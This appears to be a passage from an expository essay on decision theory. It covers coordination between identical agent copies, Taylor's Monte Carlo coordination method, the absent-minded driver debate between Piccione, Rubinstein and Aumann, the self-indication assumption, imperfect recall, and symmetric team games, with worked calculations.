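In Dai's A/B game, the method reaches the best joint result from almost any starting point. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the estimated chances that copies 1 and 2 print A. A small increase in *p*₁ improves the expected total at a rate of 20(1 − 2*p*₂), and a small increase in *p*₂ improves it at a rate of 20(1 − 2*p*₁). If the chances start at 0.51 and 0.49, the rates are 0.4 and −0.4, so *p*₁ rises, *p*₂ falls, and small steps eventually lead to AB. Any difference between the two chances grows, while any bias they share shrinks. If the chances start exactly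 equal, both move to one half and stay there. Nesov's small tilts, by contrast, worked only if they pointed the right way. But both copies have to begin with the same guess and revise the entries for both inputs, which is already close to choosing a whole policy.

The method fails in the card game with a bonus of 10. If both chances of printing A start at 0.8, raising either one increases the total, so the process ends at AA, for a total of 19.

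Diffractor also proposed a cruder version that calculates the gradient once and takes the action it favors. In the Surprise Game, the agent then fights if it thinks it fights less than a quarter of the time, and plays safe if it thinks it fights more often. Diffractor would combine this with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market of simulated traders. If the agent's behavior predictably contradicted its estimate, traders would profit by correcting the estimate. The estimate should therefore stay near one quarter, and the agent should fight about a quarter of the time without tossing a coin.

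Diffractor argues for both versions but doesn't prove that they work. The main hope is that a space with so many dimensions has few places to get stuck, as seems to be true of neural networks. Some planning software for teams of machines provides modest support for this. It improves one machine's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. This guarantees only an equilibrium, but one such program often gets close to the best joint plan. An agent still can't tell from any of this how far from the best policy it has stopped.

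### Revising one choice at a time

Taylor had proposed a method in August 2018 that guarantees something close to the best joint result, and linked to it in the comments under Diffractor's first post. It is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores a large set of possibilities by making random changes, with the odds set so that it spends most of its time at the good ones.

The players go through many practice rounds before the real one. These could be past games, or games between ever more powerful agents that can each simulate the earlier rounds. In the first round everyone chooses at random. In each later round, a random number that all the players can see picks one of them, and the rest repeat their last action. The selected player replaces its action with a random one with probability

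exp(−α(U − *u*)),

where U is what the players earned in the last round, *u* is the lowest possible payoff and α is a positive number that Taylor chooses. Otherwise it too repeats its action. A player is thus less likely to change after a good round.

In the long run, the chance of finding the players at a joint choice *a* is proportional to exp(αU(*a*)). The proof needs one cancellation. Take two joint choices, *a* and *b*, that differ in one player's action. The long-run chance of being at *a* and moving to *b* is proportional to

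exp(αU(*a*)) × exp(−α(U(*a*) − *u*)) = exp(α*u*).

U(*a*) has dropped out, so moves from *b* to *a* are as common as moves from *a* to *b*, and the proportions stay the same. Every joint choice can lead to every other, and the players sometimes stay put, so the process settles into these proportions wherever it starts. With a large enough α, the average payoff comes as close as one likes to the best possible.

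In the A/B game, suppose α is 0.2. After a failure, the selected copy always picks its letter again at random, so it has an even chance of fixing the failure. After a success, it picks again only 1.8% of the time, and half of those picks change nothing. The copies end up coordinated in 98.2% of rounds and average 19.64 out of 20. If both copies revised in the same way every round, they would keep matching forever, but here only one revises at a time.

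The shared random number also addresses a difficulty that *Buridan's ass in coordination games* describes. Two players earn 1 each if both choose X, a varying amount each if both choose Y, and nothing if they differ. They should both choose Y whenever the varying amount is above 1. But if each sees that amount with a slight, separate error, they may choose differently. When the true amount is exactly 1, each is equally likely to see a number above or below 1, so they choose differently half the time and earn 0.5 each on average. Taylor concluded that players whose choices respond smoothly to the payoffs need some correlation between their actions to do well.

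### What the guarantee costs

A large α makes the players unlikely to leave a good joint choice even when a better one exists. In the card game with a bonus of 10, an α of 1 puts the players at BB about 95% of the time in the long run. But if they start at AA, the selected player picks again only about once in 163,000 rounds. Half of those picks give the same letter, and half of the actual changes lead back to AA, so the players need roughly 650,000 rounds on average to reach BB. A commenter made the general point that the best outcome would take a long time to find. Taylor agreed that the algorithm wasn't practical and said the aim was to solve the theoretical problem, even if the solution took exponential time.

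The time needed can be exponential. In Taylor's proof, α grows with the number of players. If the second-best payoff is halfway between the worst and the best, the proof's value of α makes the expected wait at a second-best choice longer than the total number of joint choices, so the players could have tried every policy in that time.

Players who can work out what their other options would have earned can use a faster method, log-linear learning. The selected player compares its options with the others' actions held fixed, and picks each option with probability proportional to exp(αU). The long-run proportions are the same as in Taylor's process, but when α is 1, the copies in the card game get from AA to BB in about 600 rounds instead of 650,000. Taylor knew that standard Monte Carlo methods were faster, but avoided them because they would require the agents to compute counterfactuals.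 UDT1 agents have to do that anyway, so this objection is weaker for them.

The guarantee also depends on the players sharing a payoff. If each player is instead more likely to change its choice when its own payoff is low, the process leads to mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When both cooperate, either player may change after earning 3. When only one defects, they return to joint cooperation only if the defector changes after earning 5, but the cooperator, who earned nothing, usually changes first.

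Game theorists have continued to study how separate learners can reach good joint outcomes. *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning* (2023) starts from the result that log-linear learning can find the efficient equilibrium in repeated games with identical interests. It then considers games whose state changes from round to round, where an action's value also depends on how the players will behave later. *Improved Trial and Error Learning* (2025) seeks the highest average payoff for a group of players who each know only their own action and payoff. It also discusses making random changes less frequent over time so that play settles into a good outcome.

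In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026), each player also sends one random bit per round to signal whether it is content. Under uniform exploration, the method most often selects the equilibria that best balance total welfare and stability. The copies in Dai's game can't communicate and play only once, so to use any of these methods, each copy would have to simulate all the rounds itself, with the same random numbers as the other.

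## The absent-minded driver

Unlike the copies that see a red or a blue card, the absent-minded driver makes two decisions that he can't tell apart, so a single input has to cover both. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), he sits in a bar, planning his trip home on the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at the second he won't remember having passed the first.

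He would like to pass the first exit and take the second, but he has no way to plan this. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. He can do better by leaving each choice to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, then

value of the plan = (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 + *p*² × 1 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. The plan is then worth 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would be worth 1.25.

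Nobody in the debate disputes this calculation. They disagree about what he should think when he reaches an exit.

### At the exit

In UDT1, the world program calls S twice on the same input. Suppose S can return a probability *p*, and a device draws lots separately at each exit. The same probability then applies at both exits, so the mathematical intuition, M, doesn't have to estimate another copy's output. S maximizes 4*p* − 3*p*² and returns 2/3. This calculation doesn't depend on which exit S has reached. A commenter on Dai's post about the problem agrees that this works, but finds it unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

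A driver who updates does ask. If he planned on 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every drive and the second on two drives out of three. Over three drives he sees five exits on average, and three of them are first exits, so he gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. Call this probability α. Piccione and Rubinstein suppose that he can now choose a new *p* for this exit and for any exit still to come. From the first exit, the rest of the drive is worth 4*p* − 3*p*². From the second, it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. He therefore maximizes

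α(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3*p*)

and the best choice is *p* = (7α − 3)/(6α). With α at 3/5, that is 1/3. He expects 1.8 from continuing with probability 1/3 and only 1.6 from his original plan, so he drops the plan, although he always knew that he would reach an exit. If he does this at every exit, he averages 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, no more than he would get by never exiting.

In his calculation, a new choice changes what he will do at a later exit but not what he did at an earlier one. A driver who continues only a third of the time reaches the second exit less often, so α should be 3/4, and the formula then recommends 1/2. In general, a driver who planned on *p* wants to switch to 2/3 − *p*/2. The only plan he would not want to change is 4/9, which is worth about 1.19, less than the coin toss.

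Letting α change along with *p* doesn't help either. A reader of Dai's post substituted α = 1/(1 + *p*) and got

(8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*)

which is highest at about 0.53. The numerator is twice the value of the plan, because every drive that earns anything passes through both exits and counts twice. The denominator is the average number of exits per drive. The formula thus gives the average payoff per exit seen, but the driver wants the highest payoff per drive.

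Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, answered that the considerations at the bar and at the exit do differ, but without any paradox. Their driver updates, then holds the choice at the other exit fixed. Let *q* be the probability of continuing at the other exit, so that α = 1/(1 + *q*). Then

value of continuing = α(4 − 3*q*) + (1 − α) × 1 = (4 − 2*q*)/(1 + *q*)

value of exiting = α × 0 + (1 − α) × 4 = 4*q*/(1 + *q*)

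If *q* is 2/3, exiting and continuing are both worth 8/5, so he has no reason to change his plan. If *q* is lower, he should continue, and if it is higher, he should exit, so 2/3 is the only stable plan.

| Driver | Chance that this is the first exit | Choice at the other exit | Verdict on a plan of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT1 | not needed | changes with this one | the best plan |
| Updates and replans | 3/5 | changes only if it is still to come | switch to 1/3 |
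| Updates and holds the other exit fixed | 3/5 | stays at 2/3 | no gain from changing |

### The other self as environment

Aumann and colleagues treat the driver's other self as part of his environment. The number *q* affects both where he probably is and what will happen if he continues, but his present choice changes neither. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their 1997 reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein quote Aumann and colleagues as saying that the driver can determine the action only at the intersection where he is. Aumann and colleagues add that he knows the same reasoning must apply at the other intersection. He uses this knowledge to work out *q*, but holds *q* fixed when comparing his options.

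Piccione and Rubinstein ask what "mysterious psychic process" makes the driver think that a change of action now would be a one-time event, even though he will face identical circumstances again. Their question fits UDT1 well, since a supposition about S's output on this input applies to both exits.

UDT1 and Aumann's driver agree on 2/3, but only UDT1 ranks it above the alternatives. When *q* is 2/3, Aumann's driver finds continuing and exiting equally good, so any probability would do as well for this one choice. If he can't randomize, he has no stable plan. A driver who expects always to continue thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so he expects 2 from exiting and 1 from continuing. A driver who expects always to exit knows that he is at the first exit. Under the causal reasoning described in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), he expects 4 from continuing because he thinks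 he would then leave at the second exit. But if he reasons the same way at the second exit, he ends up at the motel. Without randomizing, UDT1 continues, because always continuing yields 1 and always exiting yields 0.

With other payoffs, UDT1 and Aumann's driver can disagree even when randomizing is possible. Suppose leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0 and reaching the motel is worth 2. A plan to continue with probability *p* then has a value of 1 − *p* + 2*p*², and the best plan is always to continue, which has a value of 2. Yet always exiting is also stable for Aumann's driver. He is sure that he is at the first exit, and he expects to take the second exit if he continues now, so continuing looks worse by 1. Continuing with probability 1/4 is stable as well, because both options are then worth 0.8 to him, though this is the worst plan, with a value of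 7/8. UDT1 compares the plans for all values of *p* and chooses always to continue.

Aumann and colleagues could accept all of this. In the passage that Piccione and Rubinstein quote, they say that the driver can coordinate only at the planning stage, before he sets out. In a 2009 post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai asked why they hadn't simply told the driver to remember or recompute the plan at each exit. A reader objected that they had never given up the plan and had only wanted to show where the reasoning that seemed to contradict it went wrong.

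Piccione and Rubinstein were still not convinced that there was one right analysis. In their reply, they sort the critics by whether they give the driver a planning stage and how much control they give him over his later behavior. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, for instance, let him replan only at the first exit, which makes α equal to 1 and gives 2/3 again. Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a test in which a program tells the driver what to do, then offers to replace itself with one that continues with a fixed probability *p*\*. An updating driver who planned on 2/3 accepts an offer of 1/3, since he expects 1.8 instead of 1.6. UDT1 would refuse every offer. Accepting on this input means accepting at the first exit, so the whole drive would be worth 4*p*\* − 3*p*\*², which is never more than 4/3.

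The disagreement has continued since that exchange. Milano and Perea, who propose two solutions, write that in most existing papers, the planned probability is no longer optimal once the driver sees an exit and updates.

### Taylor's result

For Aumann's driver, the value of continuing minus the value of exiting is (4 − 6*q*)/(1 + *q*). The numerator is the slope of the original plan's value. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) shows that a similar connection holds much more widely.

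A *memoryless Cartesian environment* is a system that moves from state to state until it reaches a terminal state, which has a utility. In each earlier state, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The state, the action and chance determine the next state. The agent can't remember earlier observations, so its policy depends only on the current one. "Cartesian" refers to the clean boundary between agent and environment. Newcomb's problem fits this definition if the predictor runs a copy of the agent, but whoever models the problem has to mark the simulation as a place where the agent acts.

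The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) is a rule for judging which state an agent is in. In Taylor's version, the agent weighs each state that would give it its present observation by the expected number of times it will be there. The driver visits the first exit once and the second *p* times on average, so their weights are 1 and *p*. Taylor uses "UDT policy" to mean a policy with the highest expected utility at the outset, which is the kind UDT1.1 selects.

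The theorem is that every such policy is consistent with causal decision theory and SIA. This means that if the policy ever takes an action on some observation, a causal reasoner who uses SIA probabilities and expects to follow the policy everywhere else can't find a better action.

To see why, let F(*s*) be the expected number of visits to state *s*. Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the expected utility of taking action *a* once in *s* and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the best policy sometimes takes action *a* on an observation, but the causal reasoner prefers *b*. Now shift a small probability ε from *a* to *b* whenever the agent makes that observation. The expected utility changes by

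ε × Σ F(*s*) [Q(*s*, *b*) − Q(*s*, *a*)] + terms in ε² and higher powers

where the sum covers the states that produce the observation. It is positive, because the causal reasoner prefers *b*. The higher powers come from runs in which the shift alters two or more actions, and these become negligible if ε is small enough. The shifted policy would then be better than the best policy, which is impossible.

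If the driver raises *p* by ε at both exits, his expected payoff changes by exactly ε(4 − 6*p*) − 3ε². At *p* = 2/3 the first term is zero, so raising *p* by 0.1 at both exits lowers his expected payoff by 0.03, but a driver who thinks he is changing only one choice expects no loss.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a similar result for decision problems with forgetting, after discussions with Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson. Taylor stresses that the converse is false, for the same reason that not every Nash equilibrium in a cooperative game is the best one. An example is the driver who always exits and gets 1 when he could have had 2. In Taylor's account, a UDT agent uses causal decision theory with SIA, plus something that ensures its policy is globally best. Taylor doesn't know how to extend this to problems like "Agent simulates predictor", where no clean boundary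 separates the agent from the environment.

### Imperfect recall

A decision problem has *imperfect recall* if the agent sometimes lacks information that it had earlier. An agent with perfect recall can safely decide one step at a time. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, its strategy is optimal if it can never gain by changing only the action it takes on its present information. Forgetting removes this guarantee, and Aumann, Hart and Perry note in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) that it can also change an agent's probabilities when no new information arrives. The mathematics of imperfect recall also covers an organization whose members can't communicate. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues add, in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), the case of a program that runs in several places or inside a simulation.

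Oesterheld and Conitzer rank three standards for a policy. The strictest requires that no other policy has a higher expected utility. A policy meets the next standard, evidential equilibrium, if the agent can't raise its expected utility by changing its choice everywhere that one input occurs while keeping its choices on other inputs fixed. It meets the weakest, causal equilibrium, if the agent can't raise its expected utility, calculated with SIA probabilities, by changing a single choice. Every best policy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one, but neither statement holds in reverse.

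Their example has two inputs, and the agent may receive the first of them twice. On the first input it chooses L, C or R, and on the second it chooses X or Y. If *l*, *r* and *x* are the probabilities of L, R and X, the policy is worth

5*lrx* + *r*(1 − *x*)

Always choosing C and X earns nothing, but it is a causal equilibrium because the prize of 5 requires both an L and an R, which no single change can produce. An evidential reasoner would switch to an even mixture of L and R on the first input, which is worth 5/4. But an evidential reasoner would also be satisfied with always choosing R and Y, which is worth 1, because R is the best choice on the first input given Y on the second, and vice versa.

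UDT1 meets only the evidential standard if M treats its outputs on other inputs as fixed. A commenter on Taylor's post thought that an agent with more realistic beliefs about those outputs would come close to UDT1. Oesterheld warned in the same discussion that the guarantee fails if an evidential reasoner also takes into account dependences between different observations with the same structure, as Conitzer had shown. UDT1 does take these dependences into account when M detects them, so a best policy may not come out best when UDT1 evaluates one input at a time.

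The evidential standard uses a different rule for beliefs, which philosophers call *halving*. It takes the probability of each complete drive and divides it equally among the exits the driver reaches. If he plans to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, a third of drives end at the first exit and the other two thirds reach both, so he assigns probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 to being at the first exit. If his choice governs both exits, the shares for each drive add up to that drive's full probability, and he maximizes 4*p* − 3*p*². *The Absentminded Driver* (Schwarz 2008) argues that the paradox depends on the rival "thirder" view, the one behind SIA, and disappears for halfers.

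But halving can lose money for an agent that judges each choice separately. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with a fair coin, where the agent faces one decision if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. At each decision, someone offers a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A halfer gives heads a probability of 1/2, so it values each bet at 5 cents. But an agent that always accepts will lose $2 on tails, for an average loss of 45 cents. An agent that treats its acceptance as covering both decisions would foresee this and refuse. UDT1 refuses without either rule, because it considers the whole run in each world.

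Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the agent has only one input, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. Randomized choices on a single input can therefore make the best policy hard to find for UDT1 as well as UDT1.1. Causal equilibria are easier to find, though the worst cases are probably hard too. They are exactly the policies where the slope gives no direction of improvement, so gradient methods can search for them.

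### When the lots are part of the input

In Dai's version of the driver, S returns only EXIT or CONTINUE, and the randomness comes from its input. The world program calls S on one random string at the first exit and on another at the second. The average payoff over all pairs of strings is highest if S returns EXIT on a third of the strings.

S now has many inputs instead of one. Suppose there are only three possible strings, and the two draws are independent.

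| Strings on which S continues | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 1 |

A copy running UDT1 has one string and must predict the outputs on the other two. If it predicts that both will be CONTINUE regardless of its own output, it should return EXIT. But if S reasons this way on all three strings, it always exits and earns 0. If M predicts that the outputs will all match, S compares 1 for continuing with 0 for exiting, and always continues. To earn 4/3, S would have to exit on exactly one string, and it has no reason to prefer any of the three. With 30 strings, 30,045,015 mappings tie for the best.

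The A/B game has the same difficulty, and UDT1.1 solves both problems by searching through whole policies. Dai's answer relies on such a search. UDT1 solves the driver's problem when a device draws lots after S has answered. When the lots are already in the input, UDT1 solves it only if M treats the strings unequally in a helpful way.

### Symmetric teams

Now put a red sign at one exit and a blue sign at the other, in random order. If the driver continues with probability *r* on red and *b* on blue, his plan is worth

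2*r* + 2*b* − 3*rb*

If both probabilities are 2/3, the plan is again worth 4/3, and changing either one alone doesn't affect its value. But always continuing on red and exiting on blue is worth 2, because the driver gets home whenever the red sign comes first. In the 1997 debate, the economist Itzhak Gilboa modeled the driver as two separate agents, and Piccione and Rubinstein noted that Gilboa's game has this extra equilibrium, which the original driver can't reach.

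*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies this situation for any number of players with a common payoff. If interchangeable players all use the same strategy, and no small change that they all make together would help, then no player can gain by changing alone, however large the change. The proof resembles Taylor's. If one player could gain by switching to some action, then all of them could gain by shifting a tiny probability to it, since the chance that this alters two players' actions at once is negligible.

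In one example, two taxis serve two groups, one going home and the other going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. The best shared strategy is for each taxi to toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can raise that average alone, but if one favors the group going home, the other should serve the group going to work. An engineer who has trained a single policy for both taxis and arrived at the fair coin therefore can't improve the average by retraining one taxi, and would have to change both.

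Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in certain ties, a shared strategy of this kind is also stable under small joint changes exactly when it involves no randomizing. In tests on games with random payoffs, 36% to 60% of the best shared strategies they found involved randomizing and were therefore unstable. In games that reward everyone for choosing the same action, none of the best shared strategies they found involved randomizing.

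A shared strategy can also be sensible when dividing the roles would earn more. Ten robots earn 1 if all of them play *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one plays *b* and the other nine play *c*. Anything else earns nothing. If each robot plays *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, exactly one plays *b* only 39% of the time, so robots that can't tell themselves apart should all play *a*. If the robots were numbered, a single policy could assign *b* to robot 1 and *c* to the rest.
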